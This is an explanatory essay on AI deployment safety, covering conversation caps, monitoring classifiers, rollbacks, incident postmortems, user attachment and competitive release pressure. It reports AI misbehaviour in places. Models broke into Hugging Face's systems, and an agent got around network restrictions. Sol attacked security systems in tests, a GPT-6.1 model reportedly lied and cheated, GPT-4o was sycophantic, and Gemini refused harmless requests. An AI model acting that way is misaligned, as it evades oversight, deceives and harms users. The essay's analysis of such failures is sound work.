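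Most of these experiments measured accuracy or personality, but OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that safeguards can also weaken in long conversations. It wrote that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give a reply that breaks its rules after many messages. OpenAI did not say how often this happened or after how many turns, though it had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product.

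### Reminders, time limits and other interruptions

OpenAI began showing break reminders during long ChatGPT sessions in the same month. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots in force since January 2026, requires reminders for users the operator knows are minors. At least every three hours, the chatbot must suggest a break and state that it is not human. Roose's two-hour conversation with Bing would have been too short to require a reminder.

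A reminder may help someone who has lost track of time, but it doesn't change how the chatbot behaves. If the user dismisses it, the model continues from the same transcript, with the same errors and persona.

Daily time limits have the same gap. In October 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and planned to reduce that further. Some teenagers were attached to their characters and might have been distressed by an abrupt end, so the limit was a reasonable way to wind down their use. It would have been a poor way to prevent drift, because a conversation can get very long in two hours and the user can return to it the next day. Both kinds of rule also depend on knowing who is a minor.

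Anthropic took another approach in August 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in extreme cases of persistent abuse. It did so mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare, and told them not to use this ability when a user might be about to harm themselves or others. That exception is important because a person in crisis may take a sudden ending as a rejection. Relying on a chatbot to end conversations that have gone wrong is also a problem, because one that has drifted into agreeing with a user's delusions is a poor judge of whether to stop.

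A separate classifier that reads the whole conversation avoids that problem because it isn't a participant. It can also respond to the conversation's content instead of its length, for example by handing the conversation to a fresh model with a short summary or by showing a crisis line number. OpenAI monitors whole sessions of its long-running agents for similar reasons.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. If the classifier rereads everything after every turn, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 turns over a 50-turn conversation. Checking after every tenth turn reduces this to 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 = 150, but a dangerous reply could then go unnoticed for up to nine turns. A sensible compromise would be to check often once the conversation becomes personal and rarely while it concerns routine work such as a spreadsheet. Lu and colleagues suggest that developers could also track a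 model's position on the assistant scale during use, which might show them when to look more closely.

### When a temporary cap makes sense

Turn limits make chatbots less useful to ordinary users. Microsoft's figures imply that at least a tenth of Bing conversations had been longer than five turns. Tech Newsday reported that the low caps made Bing useless for technical work such as coding. Today a cap that low would make most chatbots useless for serious work.

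People can also get around a cap by starting a new conversation. If the problem is that the model has become confused by its own replies, a new conversation fixes it. Microsoft's daily limits always allowed at least ten full sessions, so the company was evidently content for people to continue with a clean transcript. Restarting does undermine the cap when the danger comes from the user, since an attacker can paste the old conversation into the new one and a lonely person can open ten chats in a row. Chatbots that keep memories between conversations also make a restart less clean than it was in 2023.

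The strongest objection to a cap is that it can hide the fault it was meant to contain. If no conversation lasts longer than five turns, the operator cannot learn how the model behaves in longer ones. Complaints stop, and the company may conclude that it has fixed the model. To check, it has to let some people have longer conversations, ideally by giving a small random group a higher limit and comparing their conversations with everyone else's. Microsoft raised its limits in steps, which was better than removing them at once, but it published no such comparison.

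This is also slow because long conversations are rare. By the rule of three, an operator needs about 3,000 of them without a hostile reply to rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If 1% of conversations are long, that takes 300,000 conversations in the group with the higher limit. Simulated users can produce 3,000 long conversations much sooner, and testers can steer them towards the subjects that cause drift. Real users will still do things that nobody thought to simulate, so the operator needs both simulated and real conversations.

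A temporary cap is therefore justified when a fault clearly gets worse as conversations get longer, the harm is serious, and the operator doesn't yet know how to fix it. Bing met these conditions in February 2023. Microsoft could impose the cap within a day. The cap affected a preview of a search engine that most people used briefly, and it stopped conversations like Roose's while engineers worked on the model. If the fault also appears in short conversations, as the *Avatar* exchange suggests Bing's may have, the operator should consider withdrawing the version as well.

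The operator should announce what would lead it to raise the cap, such as a low enough rate of bad replies in longer test conversations, and set a date to review it. It should warn users before the last turn, as Microsoft did with a turn counter, and offer a summary that they can check and carry into the next chat. The cap should not cut off someone who has just mentioned suicide. The operator needs a safer model or a human ready to take over in that case, and it shouldn't offer long conversations until it has one or the other.

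## How quickly can a model be withdrawn, and what cannot be undone?

When an operator decides to withdraw a faulty version, the fault has usually been affecting users for some time. Time to recovery runs from the moment a fault reaches users until it stops affecting them. Somebody has to notice the fault and find its source (detection), somebody with authority has to choose a response (decision), and engineers have to carry it out (execution). The number of replies affected is roughly

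replies per day × share affected × (detection + decision + execution)

A small fault can do as much damage as an outage if nobody finds it. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers for 24 days. If traffic was steady, the misrouted requests equalled about 4.6 hours of the model's total traffic.

### Detection usually takes longest

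Engineers can recover quickly when a fault makes requests fail, because servers count failures automatically. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a faulty code change on 9 July 2025. Engineers rolled it back, and the disruption lasted about 20 minutes for one model and 35 minutes for ChatGPT's search function.

Faults in what a chatbot writes or draws have lasted much longer:

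| Fault | Time until the company acted | Time until the fault stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | 16 hours | 16 hours, when xAI disabled the bot |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, April 2025 | 3 days | About 5 days |
| Stray characters in Claude's replies, August 2025 | 8 days | 8 days |
| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | About 3 weeks | About 3 weeks, when Google switched them off |
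| Misrouted Claude requests, August 2025 | 30 days | 44 days |

Companies rarely publish when they first noticed a fault, so outsiders often can't tell how long it took to detect the fault and how long it took to decide what to do. The misrouted Claude requests are an exception. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, and Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, so 24 of the 30 days had passed before the problem became obvious even to users.

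If detection takes 30 days, cutting the time needed to withdraw a model from a day to a minute shortens the total time by only about 3%. Fast withdrawal matters more for an agent that can do serious damage in seconds, provided monitoring detects the problem at once. It also matters when a fault blocks its own repair, as happened on the computers CrowdStrike's update crashed. A chatbot that runs on its operator's servers mostly avoids this problem.

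### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each kind needs its own software. Three faults overlapped in August and September 2025, as McAllister (2025) explained in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*:

- From 5 August, some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer conversations. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers, and the misrouted share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour two days later. A user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server.
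- From 25 August, a wrong setting on Google's chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or syntax errors in code.
- Also in late August, an update to the code that picks each token exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. To save time, the chips used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and it sometimes discarded the likeliest one.

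Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, unknowingly hiding the compiler bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause.

Each fault had different symptoms on different machines, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. The compiler bug could disappear when an engineer turned on debugging tools. Anthropic normally sends changes to small canary groups first, but its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

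Even after Anthropic found the causes, it was hard to tell when the faults were fully fixed. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), it reported two faults resolved on 9 September. Three days later it added that one of them had also affected an older model, Opus 3. The stray characters also ended at different times on different models, stopping on the Opus 4 models on 28 August but continuing on Sonnet 4 for another five days.

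An operator can roll back a suspicious change before understanding the fault. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but it rolled back the update there as a precaution. Rollback works best with one fault at a time. If three changes are each causing trouble, many of the complaints will continue after one is undone, and staff may wrongly conclude that that change was harmless.

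Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on the live service, and better tools for investigating complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck that there seemed to be no unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. His criticism is reasonable, because checking whether the most likely token is kept is far easier than measuring a slight decline in essay quality. But the compiler bug appeared only with certain models and batch sizes, so a simple test could have missed it. Anthropic did add an automatic check for unexpected characters.

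### From halting a job to retraining the model

An operator can respond to a fault in seconds or in months. The faster responses mostly contain a fault without curing it.

OpenAI's Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It covers training, evaluations, agents and data processing. To stop a job, a monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the server finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the delay comes from a temporary store of permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse every request.

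Stopping a research job differs from rolling back a public product because it doesn't return any users to an earlier version. OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised system with its own emergency procedures, so the 35-second figure doesn't show how fast the company could withdraw a model from ChatGPT. Refusing everything when the control system fails also makes more sense in research, where a needless stop wastes time and money, than in ChatGPT, where it would cut off hundreds of millions of people.

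A halt can still be expensive. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company paused frontier models in research runs that could execute code. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards has been very costly and has delayed its research.

Editing the system prompt takes minutes, and OpenAI did it the night before it began its GPT-4o rollback. But a new instruction may not override what the model learned in training, and the prompt itself can cause the fault.

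Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on Musk's social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. According to xAI, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally restored discarded instructions. These changed how Grok interpreted users' posts, and according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, Grok drew on posts with extremist views and amplified them. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

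That explanation may be incomplete. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had deliberately changed Grok's published instructions to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On 9 July Musk blamed Grok for being too compliant with users. According to Maginative, he wrote three days later that he had spent several hours on the system prompt without solving the problem, because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". These causes could all have contributed, in which case removing the discarded instructions made Grok less faulty, but only a new model could fix the rest.

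**Switching off one function.** xAI froze Grok's account on X but let people keep talking to the chatbot privately. This stopped the public posts at once, although private users could presumably still get similar replies until xAI removed the code.

Google made a narrower withdrawal in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people but left its other image functions on. The feature had been available for about three weeks when users complained that it inaccurately put people of colour into historical scenes. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, apologised for inaccurate and offensive images. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests, according to Engadget's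 *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*.

An operator can disable a single function only if engineers have already built a switch for it and the operator can recognise what it wants to block. Nobody could have switched off GPT-4o's sycophancy this way, because flattery is not as clear a category as "images of people".

Tightening a classifier's threshold takes effect almost as fast as a new prompt. While xAI was deleting Grok's posts, it began to block hate speech before Grok could publish it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). The model may still produce the bad text, but fewer people see it. If no existing classifier detects the harm, the operator has to train one, which can take days or weeks.

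Routing traffic to an old snapshot removes a fault in the new model's weights even if nobody can explain the fault. This took OpenAI around 24 hours in April 2025, partly because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Switching back also restores the old snapshot's faults, including any jailbreaks that the new version had fixed.

Google let Gemini generate images of people again on 28 August 2024, just over six months after pausing the feature, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). By then it had a new image model, Imagen 3, and better tests. It restored the feature in stages, starting with paying users who wrote in English (Google, *New in Gemini*). Google could take this long because Gemini remained useful without the feature, but an operator whose main model is faulty needs an old version to serve while it retrains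 the model.

### What a ready rollback requires

Keeping a copy of the old weights is the easy part of a rollback. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list the lack of a rollback among the typical weaknesses of deployed systems. They also mention insiders who prevent rollbacks, which is a reason to give more than one person the power to start one.

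A quick rollback requires enough servers with the old version still loaded. Suppose a company has 100 identical servers and moves them to the new version as the rollout widens. When 5 have moved, sending all users back to the old version gives each of the other 95 servers about 5% more work. When 50 have moved, it doubles the load on the rest. When all 100 have moved, no server is ready, and engineers must reload the old model in batches while the new one stays in service. Rollback therefore gets slower as the rollout widens and a fault reaches more people. The company can keep spare servers loaded with the old version for the first days after full release, but they would sit idle, which is hard to justify when computing capacity is short.

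The old version must also work with whatever the new one has left behind. If the new version saves memories in a new format or calls a tool by a new name, the old one may fail as soon as engineers restore it. They can avoid this by making both versions read both formats until the rollout is safely over.

The faulty version's replies remain in users' conversations after a rollback, which is a harder problem. Models tend to copy earlier replies in a conversation, so if the faulty version was flattering a user, the restored version may continue to do so. A saved memory can have the same effect for months, for example if it records that the user was right to distrust their doctor. An operator could label every reply and memory with the version that wrote it, then remove or recheck those from the faulty version. It should tell users when it does this, since some will rely on those memories.

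Teams also need to rehearse rollbacks so that they find problems with the procedure before an emergency. After one outage, OpenAI promised to release deliberately bad changes to test whether its systems detect them and roll them back. In the same write-up, it admitted that it had no mechanism to guarantee engineers' access to the control system of its server clusters when that system was overloaded. It promised to build an emergency route, without which a fault that blocks access could also prevent a rollback.

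Operators need a separate plan for agents that are in the middle of a task. Suppose a coding agent has renamed half the files in a project when the operator orders a rollback. Stopping the agent immediately leaves the project broken. If the old model takes over, it has to continue a plan it might never have made. For a mild fault, the operator can let agents finish on the version they started with, or pause them when their work is next in a consistent state. If the agent is attacking someone's computers, the operator should stop it at once and repair the unfinished work later. In both cases the system needs a record of every completed action. The operator must also be able to end any programs the model has started, because they keep running after its output is cut off.

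### What a rollback cannot reach

A company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them, and weights shared only with selected people can leak. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. If a company finds a fault after publication, it can release a corrected version, warn users and ask hosting sites to remove the old files. Careful users will probably switch, but people who want the faulty version will keep it.

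A company that plans to publish weights should first do a staged rollout on its own servers, where it can still withdraw the model. The evidence from that rollout will be incomplete, because people can modify a downloaded model in ways that no hosted test covers. The permanence of published weights also benefits users, because nobody can take away a model they have downloaded.

Natanzi and Tang point out that when a chatbot has access to files, email and other tools, a failure in its text can have effects outside the chatbot. Some of these effects can be remedied, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup or refunding a mistaken purchase. But nobody can make a recipient forget an email, and deleting Grok's posts did not remove the copies people had already saved.

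Delaying an action sometimes gives an operator time to cancel it. During the first stage of a rollout, for instance, the operator could hold an agent's outgoing emails for ten minutes and cancel them if a monitor raises an alarm. This would catch a sudden burst of strange messages, but it would do little against the kind of fault that took Anthropic a month to correct.

Rolling back a model does not undo advice that users have already followed. It does not help someone who stopped taking a medicine because a chatbot encouraged it if they never hear about the rollback. Bad code can also remain in a project after the model version that wrote it is withdrawn. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted in 2025, and any errors in the replies could have stayed in those users' projects after Anthropic repaired its servers.

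Operators could do more than they usually do to warn users who may have received faulty answers. They know which accounts used which version, so they could notify those users without reading any conversations. Anthropic could in principle have sent misrouted users a list of the affected dates and suggested that they check code from that period. Notices work less well when the fault is vague. After the sycophantic update, telling every ChatGPT user that some recent advice might have been too agreeable would have alarmed some people and told most of them very little. It would have been better to notify people whose conversations a classifier had flagged as medical or financial, though some would have resented learning that the company had sorted them.

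### When users miss the old model

Withdrawing a model can itself cause harm, because some people grow attached to it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users had relied on GPT-4o for work, and others had treated it as a friend. OpenAI began restoring it to paying users within a day.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied the reaction and compared it with an earlier case. In February 2023 Replika, an AI companion app, abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Adults in other countries lost the function too, and some experienced the change as a romantic rejection.

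The researchers collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each update. They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and looked for expressions of loss and references to mental health.

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
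| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Sadness and anger related to loss also rose in both forums. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else", and the mental health posts included terms such as "depressed" and "can't cope".

We can't tell from these figures what share of users suffered, or how badly. Reddit users choose to post, and an update may prompt unhappy people to post for the first time, which alone would raise the negative share. GPT-5 also made factual mistakes and disrupted people's work, so many negative posts may have had nothing to do with attachment. The posts about loss are better evidence, but De Freitas notes that the study measured language and made no clinical assessments. He expects the people in these forums to react more strongly than average, and suspects that both their circumstances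 and the design of the apps contribute.

The study suggests that attachment is a problem for general assistants as well as companion apps. The language of loss increased after ChatGPT's change even though OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance. The smaller rise in negative posts may reflect that notice, or it may be that fewer people use ChatGPT for intimacy. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations. De Freitas doesn't regard attachment as harmful in itself, since it can give people security and support, but he worries that it leaves them exposed to a company's decisions.

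OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure somewhat understates demand, because free users could no longer choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is likely to be hundreds of thousands of people. But a company can't run every old model for ever, and the warmth some people missed in GPT-4o was hard to separate from its tendency to agree with them too much.

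Attachment can therefore make a necessary rollback harder. The people most at risk from a warm, flattering but faulty version may also be the most distressed when it disappears, and their distress may be greater the longer they have used it. A company that finds such a fault within two days can roll the version back. After a year, it may need to give users notice, let them export their conversations and support those who struggle, while limiting the model's most dangerous behaviour until withdrawal.

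## Does competition lead companies to release too early?

A fault is easiest to reverse before many people rely on a model, so a company has good reason to finish its checks before launch, but a rival's launch gives it a reason to hurry. Some companies also believe that releasing early makes AI safer. If they are right, some launches that look rushed were sensible.

### The case for releasing early

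OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to arrive in one sudden leap. It therefore treated weak models with great caution, as it did with GPT-2 in 2019. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks it can learn to make each one safe by studying how people use the one before. It calls this iterative deployment. The argument has three premises:

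- Real use reveals faults and misuse that tests miss.
- Small steps give society time to adapt.
- Waiting produces larger jumps, which are harder to prepare for.

OpenAI states the first two and only implies the third.

There is good evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss. Staff use exposed the stubbornness of OpenAI's long-running model, and a public preview exposed Bing Chat's hostility. In both cases, the company learned this from a limited group. A company can learn most of what it needs from a small cohort, provided somebody examines the results, so the need to learn from use supports a staged release better than a fast one. This argument for release also fails for harms too severe to allow even once. OpenAI acknowledges in its Preparedness Framework that new kinds of severe harm may call for strong safeguards before any such harm has happened.

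People do adapt to chatbots. Many users have learned to check a chatbot's facts, for example. But adapting takes time, and although frequent releases make each change smaller, they also leave less time between changes. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, added two more GPT-6 models later that month and planned another for October. Schools and hospitals can't revise their rules that often.

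An early launch can also make rivals hurry, which leaves society less time to prepare. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card in March 2023 that it was particularly concerned about a race that lowered safety standards. It gave this as one reason for spending eight months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch.

Waiting to release a model makes the next jump in capability larger only if the company keeps improving its models in the meantime. Suppose they improve by one unit a month. Monthly releases would each improve by one unit, and releases six months apart would improve by six. Delaying a monthly release by one month for more testing would make that step two units, or still one if the company also stopped training during the delay. The concern about larger jumps is therefore a good argument against years of secret development, but it is a poor reason to release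 a model before its safety tests are finished.

The premise also assumes that progress is fairly smooth. OpenAI acknowledges that people who expected sudden progress saw ChatGPT's release as harmful, while those who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn.

### How a rival can change the decision

Competition can lead a company to release a model too early even if everyone there is behaving sensibly. Suppose waiting a month would prevent 30 units of harm, of which the company would bear 5, through lawsuits and lost trust, and other people would bear the rest. If customers have nowhere else to go, the company would lose 3 units by waiting, so it waits. If a rival has just launched, the company would lose 10 by waiting, so it releases the model, even though the total harm is three times that loss.

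The result can change again if regulators and reporters are watching. If their scrutiny raises the company's own share of the harm from 5 to 15, the company will wait despite the rival.

These numbers are invented, and nobody outside a company can see the real ones. The public record consists of company documents, statements by named people, and anonymous accounts in newspapers. Anonymous sources often know the most, but outsiders can't judge their motives or how much they saw.

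### Tay and Galactica

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist messages and praise Hitler, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised two days after Tay's launch and described how the company had prepared. Microsoft already ran XiaoIce, a similar chatbot in China with about 40 million users. It had also tried Tay with varied groups of people and stress-tested it. Lee blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness Microsoft had overlooked.

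Microsoft went directly from these studies to opening Tay to anyone on Twitter. Releasing it to a small public group first would have limited the damage, though Microsoft would also have needed to recruit people to attack it. A week after withdrawing Tay, Microsoft accidentally reactivated it during testing and had to take it down again.

Two events around that time may have influenced the release date. Microsoft promoted chatbots at its developer conference, which began on 30 March, and Facebook opened its Messenger app to chatbots on 12 April. But Lee mentions neither in his account, so this is only a guess.

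Meta's Galactica is an even weaker example of a race. Meta trained this model on scientific papers and textbooks and released it on 15 November 2022, with a website where anyone could try it. Galactica wrote fluent nonsense in the style of a scientific paper, sometimes with invented references. Meta had warned on the site that the model could make things up. After three days of criticism, Meta closed the demonstration, but the weights it had also published stayed available.

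Meta could have given the Galactica demo to a few hundred scientists first, and they would probably have found within an afternoon that it invented facts. No rival's launch is known to have forced Meta's release date. ChatGPT appeared two weeks later with the same flaw, which OpenAI, like Meta, disclosed, and it became very popular. The different reactions suggest that public anger is a poor measure of how premature a launch was, although Meta had promoted Galactica as a tool for science, where invented references are a more serious fault.

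### Bing Chat and Bard

Microsoft and Google competed openly after ChatGPT's success. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented Bing Chat the next day. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that the race had begun and told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. His statements are unusually direct evidence of motive because he was in charge of the company.

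The rivalry was already under way in 2019, when Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Nadella and Bill Gates in an email that he was very worried about Google's lead in AI. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief as a reason to invest in OpenAI. It became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. The email shows why Microsoft wanted the technology, but it predates Bing Chat by more than three years, so it isn't evidence of how carefully the company tested the chatbot.

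In June 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing to release Bing Chat without more training. Microsoft did use a limited preview, an important stage, but it had not gone through at least one earlier check, by a joint safety board that was supposed to review releases of OpenAI's most powerful models. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that it had run small tests of the early model and that the board had approved them only afterwards.

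This is the best-supported case of a skipped stage, because there is a named witness and the company admitted it. It is less clear that the race with ChatGPT was the cause, since a user in India complained about Bing's rudeness a week before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Microsoft may instead have been hurrying to catch Google in search, or it may have considered a small test too minor for review.

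Google's behaviour is better evidence that a rival can speed up a release. It had shown a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had let the public try it only in narrow demonstrations. In December 2022 its executives told staff that a large company risked more damage to its reputation than a start-up did. The same month, the *New York Times* reported that management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google opened Bard to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

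Google probably changed course partly because it feared losing users. It probably also saw a launch as less risky than it had believed, because ChatGPT had shown how readily people would forgive a chatbot's mistakes.

Google gave Bard to outside testers before releasing it, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 80,000 employees had helped to test it, but managers were accused of ignoring the results. In April 2023 Bloomberg, which had interviewed 18 current and former employees and seen internal documents, reported that one employee had called Bard a "pathological liar" and that another had received diving advice that could have killed someone. Bloomberg also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance team, had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard wasn't ready.

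Gennai replied on the record that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experiment with warnings. She thus confirmed that reviewers had raised concerns, but denied burying them. Whichever account is right, more weeks of testing would have made little difference unless someone was willing to act on what the testers had already found.

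The clearest harm from haste was to Google. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February. This doesn't show that Bard's early release injured anyone.

### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed its tests for severe risks into a single week. According to an unnamed employee, OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the testing team, also unnamed, said the tests were sufficient but that the company was rethinking how it did them.

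In September the *Wall Street Journal* added, again citing unnamed people, that a later analysis had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. The problem appears milder in the public documents. In its August 2024 system card, OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk just inside "medium", and its rules at the time allowed it to release medium-risk models. OpenAI would probably have released the model even after slower testing.

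Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, resigned that week and wrote publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. Leike was well placed to know, but the criticism covered several years and didn't describe the GPT-4o tests.

Court filings have added little to the press reports of shortened testing. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google and cut months of planned testing to a week. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. The complaint's account of the testing is an allegation and largely repeats the press reports.

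OpenAI was also cautious with part of the same product. It demonstrated a new voice function at the launch, but in June 2024 it postponed the function's release by a month to improve how the model refused certain content. It then gave the function to a small group of paying users before everyone else. Competition may have determined when OpenAI announced the product, but not when every function became available.

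The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the process, that testers of OpenAI's models now had days where they had once had months. Some had less than a week with o3, which was about to be released. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities came to light only two months into that work. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. METR, one of the outside testers, later confirmed part of the report on the record, noting in its published assessment of o3 that it had done the work in a relatively short time.

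Four days after the article, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which said that more frequent releases required tests that could keep up. OpenAI now ran automated tests on every model covered by the framework, and slower investigations by experts only when there was a reason to. This could be an improvement, because an automated test that once took a week may take an hour, and a model that differs little from the last one needs less investigation. But automation doesn't help find the faults that testers discover by spending two months with a model, and a company that releases more often because of competition will have less time for such work.

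### A clause for responding to rivals

The same framework has a clause on what OpenAI may do if a rival is less careful. It applies when another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards", on these conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
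- It must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back this up.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) restates these conditions. The reasoning is sound up to a point. If anyone can already download a model that plans cyberattacks, strict limits on ChatGPT will stop few attackers and may hinder people defending their systems.

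The least careful company could set the level of safeguards for everyone. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards are at 8 on a ten-point scale and a rival releases a model at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective. If other companies adopted the same rule, they could all end up just above the worst one. OpenAI says it included the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", but that condition only guarantees that OpenAI won't have the weakest safeguards. The condition on overall risk does more to prevent a race, but OpenAI itself judges how its decision affects that risk.

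OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether any model's safeguards are sufficient. Under the framework, the clause's special conditions don't apply to that judgment.

In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks. The company did not invoke the clause when it explained its decisions about Astra that summer, and its safeguards became stricter.

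### The restraint of 2026

OpenAI slowed down three times in about two months. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after that first assessment.

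OpenAI reported that Astra improved greatly on its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with the usual safeguards off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of harmful cybersecurity requests that used known tricks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI credits the improvement to several long-running research projects, so the extra weeks explain only part of it.

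The delay was shorter than it might have been under a strict reading of the framework. When a model reaches the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted parts of the work and continued others under tighter controls. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in mid-August it was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI also accepted that Astra's safeguards would at first interrupt more legitimate work than it wanted, which let it launch sooner than if it had refined them first.

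Still, competition does not always seem to decide whether a company slows down. OpenAI announced a pause days after Anthropic, its main rival, said that the safeguards in Anthropic's 186-page report made one unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had once promised to pause development if it discovered certain dangerous abilities, but it weakened that promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

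OpenAI's second training pause began after an agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its latest models, abandoned the run in which this happened, and resumed on 1 October. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic, after similar incidents, had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

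ChatGPT kept running throughout, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same week it announced the pause. A training pause delays future products but costs a company little in current sales, although the security work OpenAI began around the first pause was expensive.

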